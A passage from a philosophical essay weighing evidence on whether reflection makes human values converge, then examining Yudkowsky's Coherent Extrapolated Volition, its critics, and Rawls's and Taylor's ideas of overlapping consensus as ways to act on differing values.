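Talhelm accepts the finding of divergence and suggests that it arises because modernisation sometimes works like water on a seed. Wealth gives people more choices, and they use them to act on values they already have, so groups with different values grow further apart. Many people think instead that modernisation affects everyone it reaches in the same way.

Talhelm's main new evidence comes from China, where some regions traditionally grew rice and others wheat. Rice farmers had to share irrigation and labour, and he thinks this made their regions more collectivistic. He measured collectivism with census data such as how many people divorce, live alone or live in three-generation households. In 1982 its correlation with rice farming was 0.18, which could easily have been chance. By 2020 it was 0.38 and statistically significant. Rice regions had also grown slightly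 faster than wheat regions, so if growth made people more individualistic, the correlation should have weakened.

This is suggestive, but China has only about thirty provinces, so both correlations are imprecise. A correlation can also rise because provinces follow a pattern more closely, even if the typical gap between them doesn't grow. And census data, like Schmidt's household figures, don't directly measure what people value.

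One of Talhelm's examples shows convergence instead. The share of people who thought children should learn responsibility rose from 19 to 52 per cent in Hong Kong and fell from 53 to 47 per cent in Canada. Although the shares moved in opposite directions, the gap between them shrank from 34 points to 5.

There is also evidence that countries' values are moving in a common direction. *Global Cultural Change and Anxiety in Children and Adolescents* cites an analysis in which 39 of 53 countries moved towards values such as self-expression between 1960 and 2011, though it notes, citing Jackson and Medvedev, that this may be oversimplified. Talhelm himself points out that modernisation consistently lowers birth rates and tends to raise divorce rates, and that languages are dying out quickly. So countries can have smaller families and fewer languages while their people disagree more about obedience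 and sex.

In the seed model, Talhelm agrees with the subtraction account that people's values were there all along, but he expects different groups to have different underlying values. If he is right, removing whatever holds people back could make Ruth's and Daniel's values differ more.

### Wealth, power and conformity

None of these surveys isolates the effect of reflection. When a country grows richer, its people get more schooling and more time to think, but they also get pensions, hospitals and flats of their own. A man who no longer needs his sons to support him may stop caring about obedience without reflecting on it.

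In Jackson and Medvedev's analysis, countries with similar incomes had similar values throughout the period, and income was the only national characteristic they tested that predicted how far a country's values were from the world's typical answers. But this held in Europe and not, to any significant degree, in Asia or Africa. If wealth led people to reflect and reflection led everyone to the same values, we would expect wealth to have similar effects everywhere. The regional differences are weak evidence that at least one of these claims is false, but it could be either.

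Politics also changes values. In *Clashing Values*, Akaliyski and Welzel (2020) found that in Europe between 1990 and 2014, a new geopolitical division after the fall of communism came with a matching division in values, especially those concerning personal freedom. Jackson and Medvedev note that the values of European Union members have grown more alike and less like those of Central Asian countries. People in a new member state may have been persuaded, or their schools and laws may have changed first. Governments can also encourage differences by presenting tolerance as a foreign imposition, so that rejecting it becomes a way to show loyalty.

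Values and political institutions can shape each other. Welzel (2021), in *Democratic Horizons*, reports that broad cultural zones account for about 70 per cent of the variation in democracy between countries, and that this share has changed remarkably little over time. He attributes the pattern to differences in values. But a government that lasts for generations also decides what children learn and which opinions are dangerous to express, so we can't tell from the pattern alone how much values shape governments or governments shape values.

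It is harder to tell when people share values because they conform. Inglehart and Baker found that people of different religions within one country differed much less than people in different countries did. Living together evidently makes people more alike, even when their religions differ. Jackson and Medvedev found that countries whose citizens agree with one another more tend to differ more from the rest of the world. Sweden and Norway are examples, and so are China and Ghana, where people agree on different values from those shared by Swedes and Norwegians. It's more likely that most citizens of these countries learned the same answers than that they all reached them by thinking carefully. Some may also tell interviewers whatever is safe to say.

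The surveys give moderate support to the historical claim that modernisation does not make values converge. They are much weaker evidence about what Ruth and Daniel would think if nobody were paying, threatening or watching them.

### When people talk it over

A deliberative poll comes closer to an experiment on reflection. Organisers survey a sample of the public, give them information and time to discuss it, then ask them the same questions again.

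In October 2023, Meta worked with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioral Insights Team on a poll about how AI chatbots should deal with their users. The lab's *Navigating the Future of AI* gives the sample as 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. The full report (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2024) also compares these participants with a control group. If support for a proposal rose by 8 points among people who deliberated and by 3 points in the control group, for example, the organisers could attribute the other 5 points to deliberation.

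Such a rise would not show that the countries had converged. Suppose support went from 40 to 50 per cent in Brazil and from 60 to 70 per cent in Germany. Deliberation would have changed minds in both countries, but they would still be 20 points apart. To test for convergence, researchers have to compare the gap between countries before and after deliberation, both for the participants and for the control groups.

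In 2023, the gap did narrow between people who had used chatbots and people who had not, as we would expect if the second group learned things that the first already knew. This supports the modest claim that shared information removes disagreements that come from unequal experience. It doesn't show whether Brazilians and Germans grew closer, and even if they did, agreeing about chatbots is very different from agreeing about what children owe their parents.

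Deliberation on a larger scale is possible. *Results of First Global Deliberative Poll® Announced by Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab* reports that more than 6,300 people from 32 countries took part in an earlier forum about bullying in virtual reality. Meta held another forum, on AI agents, in October 2024. Meta runs these forums to help it make decisions about its own technology, so they concern questions on which few people have inherited strong convictions. A better test would put a case like Ruth's to people in several countries. It would specify the parents' health and the value of the job so that everyone judged the same choice. Some of the people, chosen at random, would then spend months reading and talking with people from the other countries. It would be evidence of convergence if the gap between countries shrank more for them than for the rest, and was still smaller a few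 years later.

Arguments online show how much persuasion can depend on manner. Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026), in *Change My View?*, studied 3,051 discussions on a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. A poster who has changed their mind awards a badge to the reply that persuaded them. The researchers used language models to sort replies by strategy, and then estimated how each strategy affected the chance of a badge:

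| Strategy in the reply | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Conceding and compromising | +0.86 |
| Building empathy and rapport | +0.39 |
| Using logical reasoning and evidence | −0.16 |
| Challenging assumptions and arguments | −0.37 |
| Deflecting and diverting attention | −0.48 |

A positive number means that the strategy was associated with a higher chance of success. Freeborn and colleagues suggest that a concession establishes common ground, which makes the other person more likely to interpret later evidence the same way. Direct attacks may bring up the background beliefs on which the two differ. But nobody assigned the strategies at random. People may concede more when they already agree with most of a post, in which case they have less of the poster's mind to change.

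The forum also attracts people who are willing to be persuaded, and a badge doesn't show whether the poster moved closer to the people they usually disagree with. More importantly for our question, a record of who persuaded whom doesn't show why an argument succeeded. If Daniel takes Ruth's argument seriously only after she has granted him a point, her courtesy may have helped him understand it, or it may have made him more willing to accept a bad argument. Idealised reflection should keep the first effect and remove the second.

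Shared evidence can also leave people divided. In September 2018, millions of Americans watched Christine Blasey Ford accuse Brett Kavanaugh, a Supreme Court nominee, of sexual assault, and watched him deny it. Polls that Freeborn and colleagues cite found that the share of people unsure whom to believe fell from 42 to 22 per cent, while belief in Ford rose from 32 to 45 per cent and belief in Kavanaugh from 26 to 33. Afterwards, 73 per cent of Democrats believed Ford and 74 per cent of Republicans believed Kavanaugh. The dispute was about what had happened. Different prior beliefs may explain the result, as in the Bayesian examples of polarisation, but so may party loyalty.

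### People who reflect for a living

Leiter argues that the best evidence against convergence is the disagreement among professional philosophers. They know the arguments, have years to consider them and face experts who point out their mistakes. As Fitzpatrick reports his view, they come closest to reflecting under ideal conditions.

David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2020 PhilPapers survey shows how much philosophers disagree about ethics. About 1,800 philosophers answered, most of them from English-speaking countries. Of those asked about ethical theories, 32 per cent accepted or leaned towards deontology, which centres on duties; 31 per cent towards consequentialism, which judges acts by their results; and 37 per cent towards virtue ethics, which starts from good character. They agreed more about some cases. If a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, 63 per cent would turn it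 onto a track where it kills one, and 13 per cent would not.

So careful study doesn't reliably bring people to one moral theory, even when they work in the same profession and read the same books. This is a reason to doubt that convergence would come easily. But it gives little direct support to the new-differences account, because these philosophers mostly share a culture and their disagreements don't obviously come from older differences between cultures. Someone who expects convergence can also reply that a career is very short compared with idealised reflection, and that people who like arguing are more likely to become philosophers.

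Experiments by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman give another reason to doubt that philosophers are close to ideal. In a study published in 2012, they presented pairs of moral cases in different orders to philosophers, other academics and people outside universities. One pair contrasted turning a trolley with pushing a man in front of it. People who read about the push first were more likely to judge the two acts alike. The order affected philosophers about as much as it affected everyone else, and it also changed which general principles the philosophers later endorsed.

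In 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait and encouraged them to think about other versions of the case before answering. The delay did not reduce the effect. Philosophers who said they were experts on the issue or had held a stable opinion about it beforehand were no less affected.

These results weaken Leiter's argument, because some disagreement among philosophers may come from accidents, such as which case each of them met first, and idealised reflection ought to correct for those. But the results also show that expertise and a pause for thought don't remove the influence of such accidents. If the order of two short stories can affect which principle a philosopher accepts, then the order in which Ruth meets her grandmother's arguments and Daniel's could plausibly affect where she ends up. This is a large extrapolation, though, because the philosophers made their judgments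 in a few minutes, while Ruth would reach her endpoint after centuries, with time to read everything again in the opposite order.

### How strongly the findings favour each account

The evidence bears on different parts of the two accounts, and most of it bears on reflection only weakly:

| Evidence | Which account it favours | Strength as evidence about reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Hopi fieldwork and the honour experiments | New differences, because no factual error or self-interest seems to explain the disagreement | Weak to moderate; people may not have examined their customs |
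| The magistrate and the mob | New differences over weights; convergence over which things matter | Weak to moderate, for the same reason |
| Value surveys | New differences, though delay could explain part of the pattern | Weak; moderate as evidence about history |
| The 2023 deliberative poll | Subtraction, where people differ in what they know | Weak; the topic was narrow |
| Online persuasion | Neither | Very weak |
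| Disagreement and order effects among philosophers | Neither directly, but they count against easy convergence | Weak to moderate |

The subtraction account fits the evidence best where one person knows something that another does not, and worst on trade-offs, where the Chinese and American students agreed about the facts but still gave different answers. The surveys would support the new-differences account more strongly if the gaps between countries lasted another generation or two after incomes became similar.

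On balance, the findings make full convergence look less likely than partial convergence, but they don't justify confidence, because the people studied had done only a small part of the reflection that the question imagines. Ruth and Daniel would probably settle their disputes about nurses and doctors, but no study has yet tested whether people like them would come to agree on the rest.

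## Coherent extrapolated volition and what it does with disagreement

Anyone who wants an AI to act on extrapolated values needs a rule for handling disagreement before knowing how much of it there will be. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed one for an AI powerful enough to reshape the world. Yudkowsky didn't think the AI's programmers, himself included, were wise enough to write down the right values, so he looked for a way to refer the question to humanity.

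Yudkowsky's first example is a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, when it is in box B. Yudkowsky says Fred's volition is for box B, since he would choose it if he knew the facts. In this sense, a person's volition covers both her extrapolated values and the choices that follow from them. Under coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, an AI would model people's minds, predict what they would want after certain improvements, and act on the wishes that turned out to agree.

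### The improvements

Yudkowsky describes the improvements in what he calls poetic terms, then explains them. If people "knew more", Fred would ask for box B, and Ruth and Daniel would stop disagreeing about whether paid carers neglect old people.

If people "thought faster", they would find better ways to get what they want. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might prefer one that needs three ropes and a teddy bear after thinking for another week. Yudkowsky counts thinking more cleverly as part of thinking faster, so Ruth might work out how to do most of the new job from her parents' house.

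Yudkowsky would also extrapolate what people would want if they were "more the people we wished we were". Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is protecting Steve's other victims, but his real motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his own. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition does not include the murder. This condition makes the result depend on people's ideals as well as their knowledge, and ideals differ between cultures. Ruth may wish she were more patient with her mother, while Daniel may wish his mother couldn't make him feel guilty so easily. If both became the people they wish to be, their values could move further apart.

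Finally, the AI should imagine that people had "grown up farther together". People change one another, so Yudkowsky wants the AI to model them living and arguing together rather than each person alone, partly to capture the social forces that make people nicer.

This could reduce cultural differences in a way that both sides would welcome. If Ruth and Daniel grew up together for a few centuries, each could learn the other's concepts from people who live by them. But company also changes people for reasons that have little to do with understanding. Suppose Daniel's country has nine people for every one in Ruth's, and each year everyone moves a tenth of the way towards the average view. The average weight on filial duty is

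0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.43,

and everyone ends up there. Ruth's people fall far below the 0.6 at which she would stay at home, while Daniel's have hardly moved. The two cultures have converged fully, but mainly because one of them is bigger. A more persuasive culture could have the same advantage without being any wiser.

Yudkowsky allows that people might not want the AI to extrapolate some ways of spreading ideas, such as the most appealing trash-talk television. Under a further clause, a person's volition should reflect only the desires that she would want it to reflect. So Ruth could ask the AI to ignore the influence of sheer numbers, but she and Daniel would still have to agree on which influences to ignore. For example, he might see a popular film about a daughter who leaves home as an argument, while she sees it as an advertisement.

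### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky describes three ways a volition can be a poor guide to action, though he calls these measures ad hoc and expects to replace them.

Spread is unpredictability, as when there is a 30 per cent chance that Ruth would want to stay, depending on unforeseeable accidents. Muddle is self-contradiction. Ruth's volition would be muddled if she would resent staying and be ashamed of leaving, so that either choice made her wish for the other.

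Distance measures how hard it would be to explain a volition to a person as she is now. At a short distance, she would readily agree once someone explained it. At a medium distance, she would need long education and argument, after which it would seem obvious. At a long distance, it would make no sense to her. Fred's wish not to kill Steve is at a medium distance, and the galaxy-sized mind's wish for patterns of light is at a long distance.

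### From agreement to action

Coherence is strong agreement among many people's extrapolated volitions, with little spread or muddle and no strong opposition. It increases as more people actively agree, as they care more and as their philosophy becomes more settled. Active disagreement reduces it, but muddled opposition counts for less.

Coherent extrapolated volition takes into account how strong and clear people's preferences are, not just how many people hold them. Yudkowsky says that a minor, muddled preference of 60 per cent of humanity might be countered by a strong, unmuddled preference of 10 per cent. He gives no formula, but multiplying the percentage of people by the strength and clarity of their preference illustrates the idea. A majority with a strength of 1 and a clarity of 0.3 totals 60 × 1 × 0.3 = 18, while a minority with a strength of 4 and a clarity of 0.9 totals 10 × 4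 × 0.9 = 36. The minority can then block the majority but not get its own way, since Yudkowsky thinks it should be easier to counter coherence than to create it.

Any such calculation needs a common scale for how much people care, and it is hard to see where the AI would find one for people whose cultures teach them to want things in different ways. Counting settled philosophy may also favour cultures with a tradition of written argument. Ruth's grandmother could have had a firm sense of what is unfilial without any philosophy.

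Yudkowsky also requires less agreement for the AI to block a narrow range of outcomes than to bring one about, because a mistake there would do much more harm. Suppose there are 1,000 possible futures. If the AI prevents one of them, people can still choose among the other 999, but if it steers them into one, they lose the other 999.

As distance and spread increase, the case for steering also weakens faster than the case for blocking. Yudkowsky imagines an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. That is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes, though it may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake today.

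When spread and muddle are too great, the AI must not guess and should instead leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way. Yudkowsky accepts "Humanity doesn't want anything coherent" as a result, but insists that the attempt should then fail visibly and safely.

### A change of plan within the essay

Yudkowsky revised this scheme two days after writing it and left both versions in the text. He decided that he had confused two possible purposes for CEV. One was to be a system for people to live under, which he calls a "Nice Place to Live". The other, which he settled on, was to be an "initial dynamic", a starting procedure that finds out what system people want and can then replace itself.

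He now thought that the rules about coherence and influence belonged mainly to the first purpose, and that programmers should include them in the starting procedure only if they did not make that procedure too hard to change. If every change requires compromise, so does the decision whether to keep compromising, and people may never replace the programmers' first attempt. He therefore wanted a strong enough win to be able to rewrite the procedure entirely.

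The revised plan weakens the protection for minorities. Under the original rules, a determined 10 per cent could block a half-hearted majority, but now a large and determined majority might abolish the rule that allowed this. The AI would also start by asking the extrapolated Ruth and Daniel how to decide questions such as what to do about parents, instead of asking them that question directly.

### Parents and careers under the original rules

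The original rules are still the clearest account of how CEV might treat disagreement between cultures. Suppose the AI is considering three policies: providing machine care for every frail parent, rearranging work so that grown children live near their parents, and raising children to feel no duty to their parents.

In the first of three cases, both cultures converge on a weight of 0.65 for filial duty. In the second, everyone wants frail parents to have care, but people disagree about who owes it. In the third, Ruth's people think leaving parents to a machine dishonours them, while Daniel's people think family duty is a trap.

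| Policy | Full convergence | Partial overlap | Persistent difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine care for every frail parent | Goes ahead if it fits the shared view of duty | Goes ahead | Ruth's people block it |
| Work near parents | Goes ahead if the reasons make sense to people now | Daniel's people block it | Daniel's people block it |
| No sense of duty | Nobody wants it | Ruth's people block it | Ruth's people block it |

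Even full convergence doesn't guarantee action. If people would come to give the same weight only after changes they can't now understand, that distance weakens the case for rearranging everybody's work.

In the last column, the AI does nothing, and some parents in Daniel's country go without care that they and their children would have welcomed. A fourth policy, offering machine care to any family that asks, might meet much less opposition. The amount of coherence therefore depends partly on how finely the AI divides the options, because a narrow policy can succeed when a broader one fails.

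The example also shows that the rule can protect minority values only if they survive extrapolation. Suppose nine people in ten mildly want to raise children without a sense of duty, with the same strength and clarity as the majority above. Their total is 90 × 1 × 0.3 = 27, so Ruth's 10 per cent can still block them with 36. But if Ruth's people first grow up together with everyone else and drift to 0.43, hardly anyone will be left to object.

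### How much convergence CEV needs

*Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2017) says it is inaccurate to picture CEV as requiring or producing agreement on every issue. In an example from Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later article on an AI alignment reference site, people agree that they don't want a machine to turn them into paperclips but disagree about pizza toppings. The AI should stop them from being turned into paperclips but not interfere with their choice of toppings.

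CEV, then, needs only partial convergence to prevent disasters, but it needs more to choose its own replacement, because people have to agree on a procedure for handling the questions that still divide them. Yudkowsky suggests it might be enough for the AI to be 99 per cent confident that between 78 and 82 per cent of people would support a proposal. But Ruth, who trusts her elders, and Daniel, who trusts experience, might disagree as much about procedures as they do about parents.

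Leibo and colleagues associate CEV with the belief that ideal reasoners would all converge, but Yudkowsky thought it "quite unlikely" that a grand unifying theory of morality existed to be discovered. He expected that people would have to settle some questions by making a decision. He also allowed that different reasonable starting definitions of volition might lead to different endpoints, each best by its own standard. He was content with that as long as the endpoint was a good place to live.

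He did expect extrapolation to remove a lot of disagreement. The causes he lists include wrong guesses about facts, poor reasoning, and impulses that would matter less in the people we wish we were, which is close to the subtraction account. He adds that hatreds tend to cancel out, as when Israelis and Palestinians hate each other, while love for everyone, like Gandhi's or Martin Luther King's, adds up. But hatreds also add up if many groups hate the same small minority. And goodwill doesn't settle every disagreement. Ruth and Daniel could wish each other well and still disagree about what a good life for a daughter is.

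If nothing coheres, Yudkowsky would let programmers try a few other plausible definitions of what humanity wants, for instance by varying how far the AI extrapolates. A "Last Judge" would check that the answer made sense before the AI acted. Arbital says that a total failure to cohere would probably mean that someone had picked a silly definition. That is persuasive for wishes nearly everyone shares, such as not being killed by an AI. On more controversial questions, this view risks treating disagreement as a fault in the method, and programmers who keep adjusting a definition until people agree may be creating the agreement themselves. Arbital warns against making a dozen attempts, because the one that passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were all hidden.

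### What changed in the later account

Arbital presents CEV as the ideal goal for an AI that its builders can align perfectly, but advises against trying it first. The goal is open-ended and refers to itself, and even "knowing more" is hard to define without making value judgments. Arbital recommends that builders begin with an AI that carries out limited tasks, and says they could agree in advance to attempt CEV later.

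Arbital's short definition mentions knowledge, the ability to consider every argument, and self-knowledge with better self-control, but not growing up together. On that definition, the AI would mix cultures less, so a large culture would have less opportunity to absorb a small one, but the AI would also lose a way to help them understand each other.

The later account puts more weight on CEV as something people can accept while they still disagree. Two physicists who disagree about the mass of an electron can agree to let an AI work it out from the evidence, and neither would want it to use a compromise figure. The analogy is hopeful, as Arbital says, because the physicists think there is one answer, whereas Arbital considers it unlikely that all humans have the same moral question in mind. Ruth and Daniel might both accept CEV because each expects the result to favor their own view, and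 one of them could be badly disappointed.

Arbital still gives more weight to stronger preferences, so that a few committed vegans could protect animals from a majority that hardly cares. It compares this to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's proposal for a parliament of ethical theories, whose delegates can concentrate their influence on the votes that matter most to them. A 2023 note accepts a serious objection by Thomas Cederborg to one version of this proposal, in which a randomly chosen party becomes dictator if the negotiations fail.

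Suppose that 1 per cent of people would create a hell for everyone else, and that this hell is 100 times as bad as the others' preferred future is good. If the negotiations fail, the others can expect

0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01,

which is worse than nothing. They would therefore have a reason to give the 1 per cent almost anything it asked for. A rule that gives more weight to strong preferences needs some way to tell Ruth's wish to protect a way of life from a wish to hurt people.

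### Does more extrapolation make agreement harder?

Some critics think that coherence and extrapolation work against each other in CEV. *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares a fundamentalist Christian, a utilitarian, a Marxist and a libertarian. We can infer very little from their ideologies about whether they are polite to their neighbours, more about how they vote, and a great deal about what each would do with unlimited power over the universe. Extrapolation gives more influence to people's ideals, where they differ most. The post suggests first finding what people agree on, then extrapolating only that.

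A reply in the discussion says that an AI could ask what people would want if they expected the same concrete results as the AI, rather than having to extrapolate slogans. Ideals would then matter only as far as they applied to lives people might live. This answers only part of the objection. The Marxist and the libertarian may both be wrong about what their ideal societies would be like, and might like them less after seeing them, but Ruth and Daniel already know what family life is like in both countries.

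Another reply is that people could cooperate on a joint plan instead of trying to defeat one another. This would make their plans cohere without making their values converge.

Reversing the order also has a drawback. In a society where almost everyone accepts slavery, opposition to it would not be part of the initial agreement, so the AI would discard that view before checking whether reflection would lead more people to accept it. It might also discard Ruth's sense of duty without checking whether Daniel would have come to share it.

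As a middle course, Yudkowsky suggests that the AI could extrapolate until people's medium-distance wishes cohere, and let their more distant selves only veto things. That makes sense if agreement first grows with reflection and then shrinks. But in the model where Ruth and Daniel began at 0.1 and −0.1, the gap between them was 0.3 after one round and nearly 2 after eight. An AI that stopped after one round would report that they almost agreed. Whether it stopped too early or at the right time depends on whether the later rounds were an improvement.

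### Whose volitions count

Yudkowsky would extrapolate the volition of everyone alive. To explain why, he asks what advice he would give al-Qaeda programmers who were building such an AI and honestly feared making a mistake. They would ignore advice to extrapolate only people like him, just as he would ignore advice to extrapolate only Muslims. The best advice that each could expect the other to follow is to include the whole world.

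Arbital extends this to young children and to tribes that have never heard of AI, but leaves out animals, aliens and the dead. If it would be right to include them, living humans, once extrapolated, could decide to do so, whereas including them from the start might be a mistake that nobody could undo. Arbital acknowledges that the same reasoning would allow the AI's builders to extrapolate only themselves, but rejects that option in order to be fair and to avoid a fight over the AI.

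A commenter on the page replies that people could defend many other arrangements as fair. A rich person might want weights to match present influence, an old-fashioned person might include everyone who has ever lived, and someone with many children might include future generations. Equal weights would also greatly reduce the influence of the researchers, investors and regulators whose cooperation the project needs.

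None of these choices is neutral between cultures. Counting the living gives more weight to cultures with more people today. If Ruth's people think that the dead still have a claim on their descendants, leaving out her grandmother favors Daniel's view. A six-month-old in Ruth's village has not yet learned what filial piety is, so to extrapolate the child's values, the AI has to assume an upbringing, and the one it assumes will affect the result.

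Yudkowsky also worries that most people might turn out to be selfish. If 80 per cent of extrapolated humanity cared nothing for fairness, they might vote to exclude the other 20 per cent. He would allow programmers to switch the AI off, but not to adjust its answer. Cederborg (2025), in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, points out that in ordinary politics a narrow majority can't suddenly oppress 49 per cent of the population without sacrifice or risk. A majority backed by a powerful AI would not face that restraint.

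Arbital suggests a safeguard in which the AI first works out everyone's CEV, then asks the extrapolated contributors to the project to accept or reject it as a whole. If they reject it, the AI tries again without the parts of anyone's volition that would act with no concern for others if they had unchecked power. If the contributors reject that version too, the AI shuts down. This might stop a cruel majority, but if the contributors came mostly from Daniel's country, his culture would have a veto that Ruth's lacked.

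*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) objects that CEV is "volitional all the way down", because its only standard of correctness is what humanity would want. The paper proposes fixed requirements, such as honesty and obeying the law, that no extrapolated wish could override. Yudkowsky had anticipated proposals of this kind, writing that if he dared to list ten inalienable rights, he would get at least three wrong.

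### One person's values or everyone's

In 2026, people debated how much would be lost if an AI extrapolated only one person's values, even a bad person's. Habryka (2026), in *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad*, argues that rulers do many terrible things to keep power, and that a ruler who was secure, had everything he wanted and could make himself wiser would have less reason to do them. Habryka thinks nearly everyone loves somebody and shares some human sense of beauty, so most people's extrapolated values would lead to a world full of flourishing beings. He would much prefer this to an empty universe, or to one shaped by a random animal or by a current language model left to itself.

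Habryka claims that most people's extrapolated values would be good enough, without claiming that they would converge. He says that humans may diverge radically as they reflect, and he would rather have an AI extrapolate his own values than Putin's. *some biases and selection effects in ai risk discourse* includes a similar exchange, in which one side says that most of the value lies in getting any utopia at all, and the other replies that some people's utopias would be worse than death for others.

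Several of Habryka's readers doubted that cruelty would disappear. Thane Ruthenis gave the example of religious zealots who want sinners to burn in hell. Habryka answered that very few people would keep such important false beliefs once they knew everything relevant. He also doubted that rulers who enjoy terrorising people would go on to create suffering on a vast scale, and was over 90 per cent confident that Putin would not. Ruthenis replied that a zealot who first wanted a hell because God did might come to feel that a just world must contain one, and could then still want it after he stopped believing in God. A commenter on *many individual cevs are probably quite bad* (2026) guessed that about 1 per cent of people, and perhaps 10 per cent of those who reach great power, have more sadism than empathy. Nobody in the debate had data to settle the matter.

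Readers also asked whether a powerful person would reflect at all. Under CEV the AI does the extrapolating, so laziness wouldn't prevent it, but a deliberate refusal might. One commenter imagined religious people locking in their values so that they could never lose their faith. The same commenter favoured a milder safeguard, which a future self could remove only by persuading the present one. Since CEV is supposed to extrapolate people as they wish to be extrapolated, the AI would have to take such requests seriously. If people in Ruth's culture prize loyalty to what their parents taught them, more of them may ask for limits, and the cultures' values would then stay different partly by choice.

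Hanson (2026), in *AI Vs. Human Value Drift*, challenges the idea that a shared human nature keeps values within safe bounds. He argues that the values we admire in people around us come mostly from culture rather than DNA, and he points to how alien Aztec values were. Those are the values the Aztecs actually held, and some of their practices may have depended on beliefs about the gods that reflection would correct. But if Hanson is right about where values come from, Habryka can't rely on biology alone to explain why one person's extrapolated values would resemble everyone else's.

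Ruth and Daniel would both easily pass Habryka's test, since each wants a world of happy people who love one another. But they could still want very different worlds. An AI that extrapolated only Daniel's values might build a world in which nobody has to look after a parent, and Ruth might never have agreed to live there.

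## Acting on extrapolated values that still differ

Suppose Ruth's people and Daniel's people finish reflecting and still rank duty and freedom differently. They live on one planet and may have to share one powerful AI, so they need some way to act together. They could agree on rules without agreeing on the reasons for them. They could also trade, or set up institutions designed for permanent disagreement. Each option requires some agreement, but less than full convergence.

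### The same rules for different reasons

In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, Rawls (1987) argues that people in a free society will continue to hold conflicting religious and philosophical views, because only an oppressive government could keep everyone committed to the same one. He therefore hopes for an overlapping consensus on principles of justice. These principles apply only to a society's main political, social and economic institutions, so people can accept them and still disagree about what makes a life good.

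His model case has three groups. Religious believers accept the basic liberties because they think their faith requires toleration. Followers of Kant or Mill accept them as part of a wider philosophy of freedom. Other citizens don't rely on any wider doctrine, but think the political values behind these liberties normally outweigh whatever conflicts with them.

Rawls contrasts this with a *modus vivendi*, which is like a treaty that two hostile states keep only while it benefits both. To tell the two apart, he asks whether each group would still support the principles if it became dominant. Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century would have failed this test. Both thought rulers should uphold the true religion and suppress heresy, so any toleration between them would have ended once one side was strong enough. The test matters a great deal if people are building a powerful AI, since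 whoever controlled it could become dominant very quickly.

According to Rawls, an overlapping consensus survives shifts in power as long as the groups don't revise their views. But idealised reflection largely consists of revising them. A believer who gives up her religion after reflection loses her original reason for toleration, though she may keep the principle. *Rawls, overlapping consensus, and stability for the right reasons* describes citizens as developing a sense of justice and fitting it into their broader beliefs, and she might be able to fit hers into new ones. Still, a consensus among people today doesn't show that their extrapolated values would support the same principles.

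### Human rights without a shared philosophy

Rawls worked with ideas he thought citizens of a democracy already shared. Taylor (1996), in *Conditions of an Unforced Consensus on Human Rights*, asks whether the whole world could reach a similar consensus, and says he believes it could, perhaps because he is an optimist. He quotes the philosopher Jacques Maritain, who wrote in 1949 that his own justification of human rights was the only sound one, but that he could still agree on the practical conclusions with people who were just as certain of a completely different justification.

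One obstacle is that the language of rights has Western roots. A law against killing applies to everyone equally, whereas a right to life makes the protection in a sense my property, so I have a role in enforcing it and can in principle waive it. From the seventeenth century, European philosophers also used this legal idea to argue that individuals have rights before there is any government and must consent to being governed. Critics such as Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's former prime minister, think these ideas together break up communities.

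Taylor suggests separating the legal form from the philosophy, since a country might adopt either one without the other. He suspects that people will need to modify both. He doesn't think they need to name the underlying value, and scholars disagree about what to call it. Jack Donnelly proposed "human dignity", but Yasuaki Onuma objected that this was a favourite term of the same Western philosophers who developed the idea of human rights.

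Taylor presented the paper at a workshop in Bangkok. Carnegie Council's report on the workshop, *A Proposal for an "Unforced Consensus"* (1996), describes his example, which compared the Buddhist reverence for life with Western humanism. Both support human life and dignity, but on very different philosophical grounds. The Thai Buddhist Sulak Sivaraksa shows how Buddhists might justify such an agreement. According to Carnegie Council's *Sources of Human Rights in Asian Cultures* (1996), he accepts that the classical texts refer to duties and not to rights, but thinks people can infer the values behind human rights from three Buddhist principles: generosity, not exploiting oneself or others, and cultivating peace within the mind.

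A Thai villager and a Canadian lawyer could therefore both oppose torturing a prisoner. The lawyer might say that the police have violated the prisoner's rights, while the villager might say that the police have exploited another person and ruined their own peace of mind. Neither has to persuade the other about the self, the soul or the origin of government.

Some norms are harder to reach in this way. Where a culture does not readily accommodate equality between men and women, Taylor advises campaigners not to present equality as a radical break with the past, because that could provoke a fundamentalist backlash. In Ruth's country, a campaigner might argue that sons received as much from their parents as daughters did and so owe as much in return. This creative adaptation could lead people to the same rule about sons and daughters that Daniel's people accept on other grounds.

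Another participant, Donald Emmerson, objected that authoritarian states leave little room for an unforced consensus. Idealised reflection removes that problem by definition, but real negotiations over what an AI should do would still face it, because some negotiators would represent governments that punish disagreement.

### When the reasons pull apart

Suppose both countries adopt the rule that grown children must make sure their frail parents are cared for. Daniel's people see this as the parents' right, while Ruth's people see it as a duty that binds parents and children alike. For years, courts in the two countries decide every case the same way. Then Ruth's mother tells her to take the job and forget about her.

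If the mother has a right to care, she can waive it, and Ruth may go. But if Ruth has a duty that her mother can't waive, she is still bound by it even with her mother's permission. The two countries had the same rule but had never agreed on what it required in this case, because the question hadn't needed an answer before.

The countries could add a clause about waivers. Taylor notes that John Locke did something similar when he called certain rights "inalienable", so that nobody could give them up. But the countries would have to agree on the clause, and their reasons for accepting the original rule now support opposite positions on waivers.

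Technology could produce many more cases like this. Forethought imagines people designing digital minds that never complain and really do enjoy being servants. Someone who opposes servitude because it makes servants miserable might have no objection, but someone who thinks servitude is degrading would object as strongly as before. These two people could have campaigned together against slavery without discovering that they disagreed.

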